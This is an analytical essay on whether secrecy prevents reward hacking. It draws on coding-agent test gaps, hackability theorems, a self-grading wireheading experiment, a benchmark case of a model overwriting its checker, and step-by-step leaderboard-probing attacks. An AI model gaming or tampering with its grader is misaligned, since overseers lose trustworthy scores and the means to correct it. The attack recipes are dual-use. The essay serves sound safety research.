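# Whether an AI can hack a reward function it cannot observe

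## What reward hacking is, and what it means for a reward to be hidden

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score on the measure used to train or judge it without doing what its designers wanted. The measure is usually a reward function, a rule that turns what the system did into a number. One proposed defence is to hide the reward function, on the theory that a system that cannot observe it cannot find its flaws and exploit them. Whether that holds depends a good deal on what "observe" means, and on whether the system needs to identify the flaws in order to exploit them.

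In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent improves through trial and error. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. After the agent acts, a grader (a program, a model or a person) computes a reward for the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. Problems arise when the reward leaves out something that matters. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter, which may hide things in the wrong cabinets.

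A coding agent, a language model that edits software, is a good running example because it usually cannot see its grader. SWE-Gym is a public collection of training tasks drawn from real software projects on GitHub. Each task contains a copy of the project, an "issue" (a written report of a bug or a missing feature) and the tests that accompanied the developers' own fix. The agent reads the issue and the project but not the tests, and it submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward for a patch *p* as *R(p)* = 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

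That 1 or 0 is the implemented reward, the score that the grader actually computes. The intended reward is the score the designers would give if they could state exactly what they want: here, 1 for a patch that resolves the issue and breaks nothing else. The two come apart in both directions. A test can reject a sound fix because it calls a private helper function that the issue never mentions. It can also accept a bad one. On a task from the data-analysis library pandas, a patch passed every test while ignoring an option called `into` that it should have respected. A blind spot is a kind of behaviour, like that one, which the implemented reward scores highly and the intended reward does not. (Theorists call two reward functions a hackable pair when they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.)

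Blind spots are common in this kind of grader. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 distinct patches that passed the hidden tests and found 26.1% of them wrong. They counted a patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script showed it breaking something that both the original code and the developers' fix left intact. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a plausible wrong patch based on the issue alone earned full reward on 5,351 of 17,861 tasks. Builders of such task collections normally check that the reference fix passes and the unrepaired code fails, but they rarely test a wrong patch.

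### Reward hacking and reward tampering

Reward hacking means gaining implemented reward in a way that lowers or ignores intended reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an objective with a clever "easy" solution that formally maximises it but perverts the designer's intent. In an example from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

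Krakovna and colleagues call the behaviour "specification gaming", while *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploiting rewards during training and uses "specification gaming" for similar conduct by a finished system. Both exploit the same kind of flaw, so one term can cover them. The definition also doesn't require intent. A patch that passes because of an accidental oversight gets the same score as one that someone crafted to fool the tests.

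In reward tampering, the agent changes the process that computes the reward. Amodei and colleagues counted this as a form of reward hacking, but *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes it from exploiting a misspecified reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) likewise excludes gaming a rule from tampering. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting such behaviour, includes a number puzzle in which the model can access the files that check its answer and replaces the checking function with one that always reports success. The benchmark blurs the distinction slightly by classifying the modification of tests as "evaluation gaming", since editing tests that compute the reward is tampering.

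Tampering appears to be much less common than the other form. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks later rewrote their own reward function in well under one per cent of trials. Further training against gaming did not remove the behaviour, though the review also describes the curriculum as artificial.

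The distinction matters for secrecy because the two call for different defences. An agent needs write access to the grader to overwrite a grading function with one that always returns a pass, but it doesn't need to know what the old function checked. The remedy is to lock the files, and hiding the rule can at best supplement that. Secrecy as a defence in its own right applies to hacks that exploit flaws in the rule.

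### Four things "unobservable" can mean

A hidden reward is an implemented reward whose rule the agent cannot inspect. The agent may or may not receive scores from it. People also call a reward unobservable for reasons that have little to do with secrecy.

**If the rule is secret but the agent sees its scores**, it can treat each score as evidence about the rule. Everitt and colleagues write the reward at time *t* as *R(Sₜ; Θ)*, where *Sₜ* is the state of the world and *Θ* stands for the details of the reward function. An agent that does not know *Θ* can start with a probability distribution over its possible values and narrow it as rewards arrive. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, so twenty results can distinguish at most about a million candidate rules. An agent learns faster from richer feedback. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a training method for coding agents, the agent sees what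 happens when a chosen test runs against its patch, but never sees the test's source, and it may revise the patch up to five times. This feedback is meant for legitimate debugging, but it could also help the agent find out what the test fails to check.

**The rule is secret, and the agent gets no scores while it acts.** This is true of the SWE-Gym agent while it writes a patch, and of a coding agent working for a customer after training. The agent has to rely on what it can infer from the issue and the project, and on what it learned in earlier training, which can miss things the tests require. Where the tests required something the issue did not mention, Zhang and colleagues added the requirement to the issue. On the tasks they could repair this way, the model succeeded in 2.1 more of its eight attempts on average. On one task, adding a single sentence raised its successes from zero to seven.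 Secrecy is therefore an obstacle when tests require an arbitrary detail. It is much less of one when tests omit a check, since an agent can benefit from the omission without knowing about it.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) formalizes missing scores by adding a monitor to the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. At each step, the monitor either shows the agent the true reward or shows nothing. The reward exists in both cases. If a human supervisor leaves the room, for example, the task stays the same, and the supervisor would still give the same scores if present. An agent can also collect a reward without seeing it. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), pressing a button turns monitoring on but incurs a penalty. The best policy is to go straight to the rewarding cell without pressing the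 button, but the agent has to press it at some point to learn that policy.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes how an agent can fit a model to the rewards it sees and use it to predict rewards in situations where it sees none. Some rewards, however, may never be visible, and then the agent cannot tell apart worlds that differ only in those rewards. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm assumes the worst about them. In their illustration, going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold, and going left leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest. The agent can never see the result of going left, so it assumes a snake is there and goes up for the gold.

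If "left" were a blind spot, this agent would not exploit it. This is about the closest these models come to showing that an invisible reward is safe, and this result depends on a choice by the algorithm's designers. An optimistic version in the same paper returns to the unobservable action forever, trying to see a reward that never appears.

**The reward depends on facts the agent cannot perceive.** In this case, the agent may know the rule perfectly but not know whether it has met it. Suppose the coding agent's patch has to run on an operating system that is absent from its workspace. The agent can still use what it sees to estimate how likely the patch is to work, and choose the action with the highest expected reward. Amodei and colleagues note that in such cases some reward function over actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but it is often prohibitively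 hard to use. Designers therefore tend to reward what a sensor reports, which the agent can exploit by limiting what the sensor detects. For example, a cleaning robot that loses reward for every mess it sees can avoid the penalty by closing its eyes.

**The rule is too complex for the agent to predict.** Many graders are neural networks that developers train on human judgements. An agent could have a complete copy of such a network and still be unable to predict the score of an unusual input without running it. It can still learn local regularities, such as that longer answers score better, and it does not need to know the whole function to exploit them. Amodei and colleagues warn that a learned reward over many dimensions may be open to hacking if it takes pathologically high values along just one of them.

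Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment with Atari video games that supports this. The experimenters trained a reward model, froze it, and then trained a new agent from scratch on its scores. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its score in the actual game collapsed. The reward model's complexity did not prevent this. However, the agent received scores throughout, so the experiment provides little evidence about a complex rule that returns none.

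### Which reward is the hidden one

The reward hidden from the agent may be the implemented one or the intended one. In the coding example, the issue gives the agent a fair description of what people want, but the agent cannot see the tests. Krakovna and colleagues describe the reverse case, a boat-racing game in which the designers wanted a fast finish but gave the agent points for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent received the points but no information about the intended goal, and the boat went in circles hitting the same blocks.

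The argument that an agent cannot exploit what it cannot model concerns the implemented reward, because that is where an exploit pays. Hiding the intended reward offers no comparable protection. The boat did not need to know what its designers wanted in order to disappoint them. (A separate line of research builds agents that remain uncertain about the intended reward and treat the stated one as evidence about it.)

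### Agents that plan and training that selects

"Exploit" suggests someone who studies a rule, finds a gap in it and uses it. Some agents may do something similar. An agent with a partial model of its grader (incomplete or approximate beliefs about how the grader scores) can compare possible actions and choose the one it expects to score best. The success of such reward-seeking depends on how accurate those beliefs are, and keeping the reward function secret makes them less accurate.

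Ordinary reinforcement learning does not require any of this. The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes the usual sequence, in which the model acts, the episode ends, and a procedure outside the model computes the reward and changes the model's parameters. The model never sees the reward. In GRPO, a common training method, the coding agent writes several patches for each task, say eight, and the algorithm compares each patch's score with the group's average. If two patches score 1 for passing and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Each passing patch is 0.75 above the average, so the algorithm makes the choices that produced it more likely. It reinforces both patches equally, even if one is a sound fix and the other passed only because the scoring missed a flaw.

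This kind of selection reinforces whatever accompanied the reward. In the game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When experimenters moved the coin to the left, the agent kept running right. Alex Turner, in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued on similar grounds that agents need not come to pursue reward, because reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those may be about coins, rubbish or code. He added that he had not analysed how starting from a pretrained language model would change this. That is now a large gap, because such a model has read about tests and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. If it already reasons about the grader and then scores well, training can strengthen that reasoning too.

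*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares a coding agent that seeks reward with one that has only a bundle of narrow habits. Both can earn equally high scores in training, so selection alone will not separate them. When the grader is new, the reward-seeker can adapt as soon as it has some idea of what scores well, while the agent with narrow habits needs further training.

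Hiding the tests therefore affects the planning agent but has little effect on the selection process, because that process runs on the grader's side and always has the scores. However, selection can only reinforce what the agent happens to try. The same essay suggests that many current models finish training without certain hacks that would have been rewarded, because they never happened to find them. Hiding the tests could help by making such discoveries rarer.

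Researchers have not settled how strongly training pushes a coding agent to exploit gaps in its tests. Zhang and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model twice, once with the original tests and once with extra tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches. The extra tests lowered the training reward on the affected tasks by 13 points. But applying them to patches from the model trained without them lowered its reward by about as much, and the two models did not differ detectably on unseen tasks. The weaker tests had apparently not taught the model to exploit their gaps. Liu and colleagues did find that stronger tests improved results on unseen tasks, but they used single runs, while Zhang and colleagues averaged over three. Zhang and colleagues' runs also lasted only 80 training steps, which is not very long for a rare exploit to appear and spread.

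## The argument that an agent cannot exploit what it cannot model

The most ambitious case for hiding a reward is that it would make hacking impossible, rather than just harder. Suppose a company grades its coding agent with hidden tests, and the tests are so numerous and varied that no agent could predict all their results. The argument then goes as follows:

1. To exploit a reward, an agent must predict where it errs, meaning where the implemented reward is high and the intended reward is low.
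2. To predict where a reward errs, an agent must model that reward.
3. No agent can fully model this reward.
4. So no agent can exploit it.

The third premise is easy to accept for a secret rule full of arbitrary details or for a large neural network. The argument's weak points are the first premise and the word "fully", which appears in the third premise but not in the second.

### Published versions of the argument

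No published work seems to defend the conclusion in this strong form. The closest proposal is "adversarial blinding", one of ten possible remedies for reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues listed in 2016. It borrows a method that trains one network to predict some variable from another network's internal state, and penalises the other network whenever the prediction succeeds. Amodei and colleagues suggested using this to keep an agent from understanding where its reward comes from. In the strictest version, the agent would have no mutual information with the process that generates its reward, so knowing everything about the agent's internal state would not help anyone guess how that process works.

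"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested that blinding could make it "impossible" for an agent to understand some part of its environment, but claimed only that this would make the reward "difficult to hack". The paper compared the idea to cross-validation, in which researchers test a model on data they kept out of its training. The suggestion was preliminary, and the paper included no experiment on it.

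The strictest version also conflicts with training. If two coding agents differ only in that one's grader rewards fast code and the other's rewards short code, successful training will make them write different code, and anyone who compares them can tell which grader each one had. Their policies therefore contain information about their rewards, and an agent with no such information would have learned nothing from its scores. Designers could still hide the machinery of grading, such as the position of a camera or the location of a file, while letting the agent learn what the grader rewards. This would do more to prevent tampering with the machinery than exploitation of the grading rule.

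*Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) reviews a related proposal, the "inaccessible reward function", which designers might hide, encrypt or build into hardware. Its example is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. Eurisko rated each rule by how often it contributed to a good result. One rule earned a very high rating just by searching for highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. Lenat solved this by separating the code for the reward function from the code that Eurisko could modify.

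Yampolskiy expected that hiding or hardwiring the reward function would work for early agents and any others below human intelligence, but would backfire with superintelligent ones. A superintelligent agent could break the protection, get a third party to break it, or pressure its designers once it realised they had restricted its access. He also thought an agent without access to its own reward function might be less capable. Most of his argument concerns tampering with the reward function rather than flaws in it.

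### A full model and an adequate one

The conclusion follows only if the second and third premises refer to the same kind of model. Strengthening the second premise, so that exploiting a reward requires a full model of it, would make them match, but it would also make the second premise false. Suppose a coding agent faces forty hidden tests and could not write out any of them, but can predict that none will run the program on an empty file, because the project's existing tests never do. The agent can leave out the code that handles empty files and lose no reward.

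To hack a reward function it cannot observe, an agent needs only an adequate model of the grader, one that ranks the hack above the honest alternative when the grader does. A full model would rank every pair of policies as the grader does. A thousand possible policies form 499,500 pairs, and an agent could be wrong about nearly all of them and still rank the hack and the honest alternative correctly.

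The other repair is to strengthen the third premise, so that no agent can model any part of the reward. The argument would then be valid, but it would cover only rewards that are useless for training because, as with blinding, an agent that learns from its scores gains some information about what earns them.

Partial models do fail. The coding agent may be wrong about the empty file, and then it fails a test that an honest patch would have passed. Ignorance lowers the expected gain from a deliberate hack, and if the penalty for failure is large enough, honest work may be the better choice. This supports the weaker conclusion that Amodei and colleagues drew, but not the claim that such hacking is impossible.

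### Exploiting a reward without predicting its errors

The first premise is also open to dispute. To look for errors in a reward, an agent would need to know something about both the reward it receives and the intended one, because the error is the gap between them. But an agent that only maximizes its score can ignore the intended reward. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds a buffer overflow in its reward function, a bug that lets a program write beyond the memory set aside for it. For the agent, the bug is part of how the environment works, and using it is as valid as any other way to earn reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) adds that a model has no real way to detect that people dislike its solution. Training even indicates the opposite, by making the solution more likely.

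*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, manipulating the reward measurement is an agent's best choice in every state, even though the agent never observes the intended reward. In the paper's model, the intended reward depends on the true state of the world, while the implemented reward depends on what a measuring process reports. Scores run from 0 to 1. The proof assumes that one action manipulates the measurement, is always available, and always brings an expected score of 1, while honest actions bring an expected score of at most *r*, which is less than 1.

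Suppose *r* is 0.8 and each step's reward counts for nine-tenths as much as the reward of the step before. Manipulating at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Working honestly for one step and manipulating from then on is worth at most 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. Whatever the discount, the honest step lowers the agent's total by at least 1 − *r*. The intended reward is not in either sum, so hiding it from the agent does not change the result. The proof assumes that a perfect manipulation exists. It describes the best policy but does not show that a learning agent would find it.

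Their experiment bears on that last point. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence summaries of news stories. After each answer, the model graded its own work. In one condition, that grade was the reward. In another, the reward came from an external measure and the grade did not affect it. The prompts were identical, so a model could not tell from them which condition it was in.

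On the summaries, self-grades exceeded actual accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. The 0.55 gap reflects ordinary overconfidence, and the reward accounts for the rest. Llama mostly stopped doing the task when its grades counted. Its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under external grading. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got about three-quarters of its arithmetic right. The models learned the exploit in training without being given any description of the reward. However, the exploit was unusually easy, since they only had to write a higher number, and using an agent's own grade as its reward is closer to letting it tamper with the reward than to giving it a flawed rule.

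Some search processes cannot make predictions. Amodei and colleagues mention an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time. It instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. The algorithm varied the circuits and kept the ones that scored well, and no part of it represented the difference between keeping time and picking up a signal from something else that did. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes an agent without the agent having to aim at it, which is a reason to expect similar cases in reinforcement learning.

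A defender of the first premise could reply that such cases are not "exploiting", because exploiting must be deliberate. That makes the premise more plausible, but the conclusion would then rule out only deliberate reward hacking, and reward hacking does not require intent.

Not knowing what a reward stands for may even give an agent a reason to interfere with it. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* analyses an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. People send the agent a large reward to show that something in the world has pleased them, and it has to work out what. It may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute this, and an agent that holds this belief has an incentive to take control of the reward's delivery. The analysis shows that an agent's ignorance about its reward can make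 it less safe, but because the outcome is tampering, it doesn't show that agents will find flaws in secret rules.

### Whether a hack exists at all

"Unhackable in principle" can mean either that no hack exists, so every policy change that raises the score is at least harmless, or that hacks exist but no agent could find one. Only the second meaning involves what the agent knows.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the first claim a precise form. Let *J₁(π)* be the expected total reward that a policy *π* earns under one reward function, with later rewards discounted, and let *J₂(π)* be the same quantity under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies *π* and *π′* such that

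*J₁(π) < J₁(π′)* and *J₂(π) > J₂(π′)*.

An implemented reward and an intended reward are unhackable over a set of policies if the set contains no pair, *π* and *π′*, for which switching from *π* to *π′* raises the implemented reward and lowers the intended one.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a value, and the robot's total is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans. For now, the robot does not randomise, so it either cleans a room or leaves it.

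| Intended values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Implemented values | Hackable? | Policies ranked in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone scores 1, and the other two rooms score 0. Their intended values are 1 and 2. |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom score 2, and kitchen alone scores 1. Their intended values are 2.5 and 3. |

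In the first row, leaving two rooms out of the score does harm because together they are worth more than the attic. In the second row, leaving out the kitchen does no harm because it is worth no more than either of the rooms that are scored. The last two rows differ only in the kitchen's true value, and raising that from 2 to 3 is enough to create a hack.

The definition depends only on two reward functions, an environment and a set of policies, not on what the robot knows, so keeping the reward secret cannot remove a hack from a given set of policies. If the designers in the first row encrypted the reward and told the robot nothing about it, cleaning only the attic would still score more than cleaning the other two rooms.

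Hiding the reward function can sometimes change which policies are available to the agent. Suppose an agent faces thousands of tasks, each with a different flaw in its tests. To exploit the right flaw every time, the agent has to tell the tasks apart by something it can see, so it can't do this if the designers hide every clue. It can still exploit a flaw common to many tasks, or simply do plausible, incomplete work. Liu and colleagues' wrong patches, which earned full reward on thousands of tasks, were based only on the issue.

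### Why almost every imperfect reward is hackable

If the robot may randomise, the score in the second row of the table can rank a worse policy above a better one. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has an expected score of 0.5 and an expected intended value of 1.5. A policy that cleans only the attic has a higher score of 1 but a lower intended value of 1.

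Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Their first theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value. A trivial reward is safe because training on it does not favor any policy over another.

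The reason is that expected return is linear in what they call visit counts. A policy's visit count *F(s, a)* is the expected number of times that it takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted. To get the policy's value, one multiplies each visit count by the reward for that state and action and adds up the results:

*J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)*.

In the robot example, we only need the probability of cleaning each room. The intended value is the sum of all three probabilities, and the score is the sum of the first two. If the robot cleans each room half the time, the score is 1 and the intended value is 1.5. If the attic's probability then rises by 0.1 and the kitchen's falls by 0.2, the score rises to 1.1 and the intended value falls to 1.4. Both formulas are linear, so this change has the same effect from any starting point where it keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1.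 For any two linear formulas, some change raises one and lowers the other, unless one of them is constant or they increase in exactly the same directions and so rank all policies the same way. The rest of the proof shows that small changes in visit counts correspond to policies in the set.

The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, on the grounds that a competent training algorithm would not settle on bad ones. Skalse and colleagues show that the set of policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best achievable value contains an open set, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies.

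A single wrong patch that passes the tests is enough to make them hackable, provided that honest work sometimes fails. Suppose one policy for the coding agent always submits such a patch, so its score is 1 and its intended value is 0. Another policy submits a sound patch nine times in ten and a patch that fails the tests otherwise, so its score and its intended value are both 0.9. The first policy gets the higher score even though its intended value is lower.

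The theorem applies less directly to language models. It covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and sets of policies that include every slight variation on some policy. A language model has billions of parameters, but that is far fewer than the number of texts it could encounter, so the policies it can express do not include every slight variation on any policy. For infinite sets of this kind, Skalse and colleagues give one example where a simplified reward is safe and another where it is hackable. For coding agents, the wrong patches that Zhang and colleagues found are better evidence that hacks exist than the theorem is.

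If a hack exists, removing it requires changing the reward or the set of policies. Leike and colleagues write that problems of this kind are "in principle solvable by improving the reward model", though "in principle" does not have the sense it has in the argument for secrecy. An improved reward would rank the policies correctly, so it could be public.

### The exception for finite sets of policies

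Skalse and colleagues' second theorem is more encouraging. It shows that if the set of policies is finite, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some other reward function that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The environments they study have only finitely many policies that never randomise, which is why the table has two safe rows.

The proof begins with the original reward and gradually turns it into its opposite. Along the way, a preference between two policies has to reverse, and it must pass through a tie first. At the first tie, the reward no longer distinguishes between some policies, but it has not put any in the wrong order. In the robot example, the attic, bedroom and kitchen start with values of 1, 1.5 and 2, and the kitchen's value slowly falls. At 1.5, the kitchen ties with the bedroom, and no pair of policies has changed places. At 1.4, the bedroom alone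 beats the kitchen alone, so the new reward is hackable.

In May 2026, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a paper mainly about agents that plan with inaccurate models of their environment, added a missing condition to the second theorem. The policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. If they do, the difference in value between any two policies is a multiple of one number, which depends on the reward. A second reward function can give that number the same sign, which preserves the whole ranking, the opposite sign, which reverses it, or a value of zero, which makes every policy tie. None of these is the safe simplification that the theorem guarantees.

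Two policies always lie on a line, so the original theorem fails for any set of two. If the robot can only clean the attic or clean the kitchen, a reward can only prefer one, prefer the other or treat them as equal. The paper describes omitting the condition as a minor oversight, and the condition is easy to meet with three or more policies. The paper also proves the first theorem again, this time by looking for a small change of policy that improves one value and worsens the other. This method doesn't need value to be linear in the quantity that is wrong, so it also covers errors in an agent's model of how the world behaves.

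The same theorem limits how much a partial model of the grader can help an agent. The agent's beliefs about the reward amount to a reward function of their own, and unless they rank policies exactly as the grader does, they will put some pair in the wrong order. The third premise therefore does imply that an agent without a full model will misjudge some choices, but the theorem does not show that those choices are the ones that involve a hack.

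Finite policy sets offer designers limited help. The second theorem shows that a safe simplification exists, but to identify it designers would need to know how the intended reward ranks the policies, and then they could reward that ranking directly. The protection also disappears if the agent can randomise freely. These rewards are safe because the agent's behaviour is restricted, whether or not the agent can read the rule. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, or using methods that don't optimise a reward.

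### From existence to discovery

The theorems rule out the first reading of "in principle" for almost any imperfect reward, but they don't rule out the second. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts a reversal even if the difference in value is tiny, or if the policies involved are so strange that no training run would ever produce them.

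It also counts reversals that nobody would worry about. A robot that solved climate change while learning to wash dishes would have a low score and a very high intended value, but training on dishes is very unlikely to produce one. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals below some threshold, or weighting each by how likely it is to arise in training, and leave both ideas to future work. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote flawed rewards by hand for a range of environments and trained agents on them. Reward hacking occurred in five of the nine settings.

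A defender of secrecy can therefore accept every theorem here and still maintain that the agent won't discover a well-hidden hack. Unlike the first claim, this one depends on what the agent knows. But discovery is still not impossible, because an agent that tries every course of action with some positive probability will eventually find any hack within its reach by chance. The remaining question is how long that takes.

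## How little an agent needs to know to find a blind spot

A search can find a grader's blind spot without any information about the grader if it makes enough attempts. Suppose that one in every 1,000 patches a coding agent writes exploits a flaw in the hidden tests. The chance that 3,000 independent patches all miss the flaw is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one hits it is about 95%. A training run that samples eight patches for each of 64 tasks scores 512 patches per step, so it passes 3,000 patches on the sixth step.

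### Search without a model

Secrecy affects this calculation only through the hit rate. An agent that could read the tests might write the exploit on its first attempt, while an agent that cannot read them has to find it by chance. A hit rate of one in 1,000 may be too low for a simple omission, such as forgetting to handle an empty file, but it is far too high for an elaborate hack. If a hack needs three steps that each occur by chance once in 100 attempts, and only the full sequence scores, the hit rate is one in a million and a 95% chance of success takes about three million tries.

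Partial credit shortens the search considerably. If each of the three steps raised the score a little by itself, the search could find them one at a time, in about 300 tries on average. Designers therefore have a reason to avoid rewarding parts of a long hack, although partial credit also helps an agent learn to do difficult tasks as intended.

Training may not adopt a hack that the agent finds only once. GRPO compares each patch's reward with the average of its group, so the effect of one lucky patch depends on the other seven. If they all fail, the average is 0.125 and the lucky patch is 0.875 above it. If six of them pass without hacking, the average is 0.875 and the lucky patch is only 0.125 above it, the same as each of those six. GRPO therefore reinforces a hack most strongly on tasks that the agent cannot yet do.

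Turner argues that reward is often more like a learning rate than a goal. A learning rate controls how much each training example changes a network. A policy could therefore learn to hit the same blind spot on nearly every task without having any beliefs about a grader.

But blind search can be slow in practice. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes many variations of reinforcement learning in which models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for hacks.

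### Learning from scores alone

An agent that uses its scores as evidence can do much better than one that relies on luck. The clearest demonstrations come from machine-learning contests, such as those hosted by Kaggle. Contestants predict a label for each case in a set, for example a set of medical images. The organisers keep the true labels secret and return a score. The implemented reward is accuracy on those hidden labels, while the intended reward is accuracy on new cases of the same kind.

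Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that raises the first without improving the second. Suppose there are 10,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. In a slightly strengthened version of the attack, a contestant who never looks at the cases does the following:

1. Write 2,501 lists of 10,000 random answers and submit each one for a score.
2. If a list scores below half, reverse every answer in it, so that a list with 49.4% right becomes one with 50.6% right.
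3. For each of the 10,000 cases, take the answer that most of the lists give, and submit the result.

The final list gets about 65.5% of the hidden labels right but 50% of fresh labels, because the scores carried no information about the fresh ones.

The gain comes from adding up many tiny advantages. A random list gets 5,000 answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and is typically about 40 away from 5,000. After the reversals, the lists are therefore right about 50.4% of the time. On any single case, the 2,501 lists then cast an average of about 10 more correct votes than an even split would give. The standard deviation of the vote is 25, so this excess is 0.4 standard deviations, which produces a correct majority about 65.5% of the time.

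Discarding the low-scoring lists, as Blum and Hardt do, would give about 61% in this example. The idea of reversing them comes from Zheng's *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), where about 1,000 submissions against 1,000 hidden labels raised the score from 0.5 to 0.8. In both versions, the lead grows with the square root of *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of labels. Four times as many lists would double the lead from 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations and raise the score to about 79%.

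This shows that an agent can exploit a reward without a full model of it. The contestant uses only whether each random list scored above or below half, which is at most 2,501 bits of information. Specifying 10,000 labels chosen by coin flip takes 10,000 bits, so the contestant cannot know the whole answer key. The contestant will still be wrong about more than a third of the labels. The contestant also could not have worked out the labels without the scores, because coin flips have no pattern.

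The attack also works against some obvious countermeasures. Blum and Hardt tested it on 12,000 labels, of which only 4,000 counted towards the public score, and the attacker did not need to know which. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but their theorem allows for errors of up to 1/√*n* in each score, which is one percentage point for 10,000 labels.

Scores that carry more information reveal the answers in fewer submissions. Many contests use log-loss, which scores a probability instead of a yes or no and penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a contestant gives a case probability *p* of being a yes, the penalty is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) larger when the answer is yes than when it is no. A contestant who enters probabilities of about 0.269, 0.119 and 0.018 for three cases makes these differences 1, 2 and 4. Each of the eight possible combinations of answers then produces a different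 total, so a single score reveals all three answers (the contestant can enter 0.5 everywhere else, which adds a known constant).

*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) reports an attack on log-loss in a real contest on cervical cancer screening. The attack achieved a perfect score and fourth place out of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard, though that stage was mostly for information and did not decide the contest. The attack can work even when the score covers only an unknown, fixed subset of the cases.

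Showing only ranks instead of scores does not solve the problem either. Zheng describes a contestant who submits the same list of answers from two accounts, except for one changed answer in the second. If the second account moves above the first, the change was correct. The contestant then changes another answer, switching accounts after each success, and eventually recovers every label with roughly one submission per label. An agent can therefore recover a whole answer key from a grader that only shows which of two answers is better, provided the comparisons are exact.

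### Defences that ration the scores

Organisers can limit the damage by releasing less information. Blum and Hardt's Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Because accuracy cannot rise above 1, a margin of 0.01 allows at most about 100 improvements, however many lists the contestant submits. Random lists soon stop producing improvements because each new record makes the next one harder to reach by chance. The number of records therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

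With high probability, the best score on the Ladder differs from the contestant's best true accuracy by an amount on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of labels. The number of submissions now appears only inside the logarithm. The drawback is coarse scoring. Zheng calculates that a precision of 0.1 requires about 1,000 labels and a precision of 0.01 about a million.

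The Ladder's guarantee also assumes that each contestant has one submission history. A contestant who opens a new account for every submission has no previous best to beat, receives every score, and can run the original attack. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) presents another attack, called "step-forward", that exploits the Ladder's announcements of progress. The attacker tries variables as predictors and notes which one caused the latest jump in the score. In a test on shuffled labels, where no variable had real predictive value, all ten variables selected this way matched the hidden labels by chance, and a model built from them strongly overfitted those labels.

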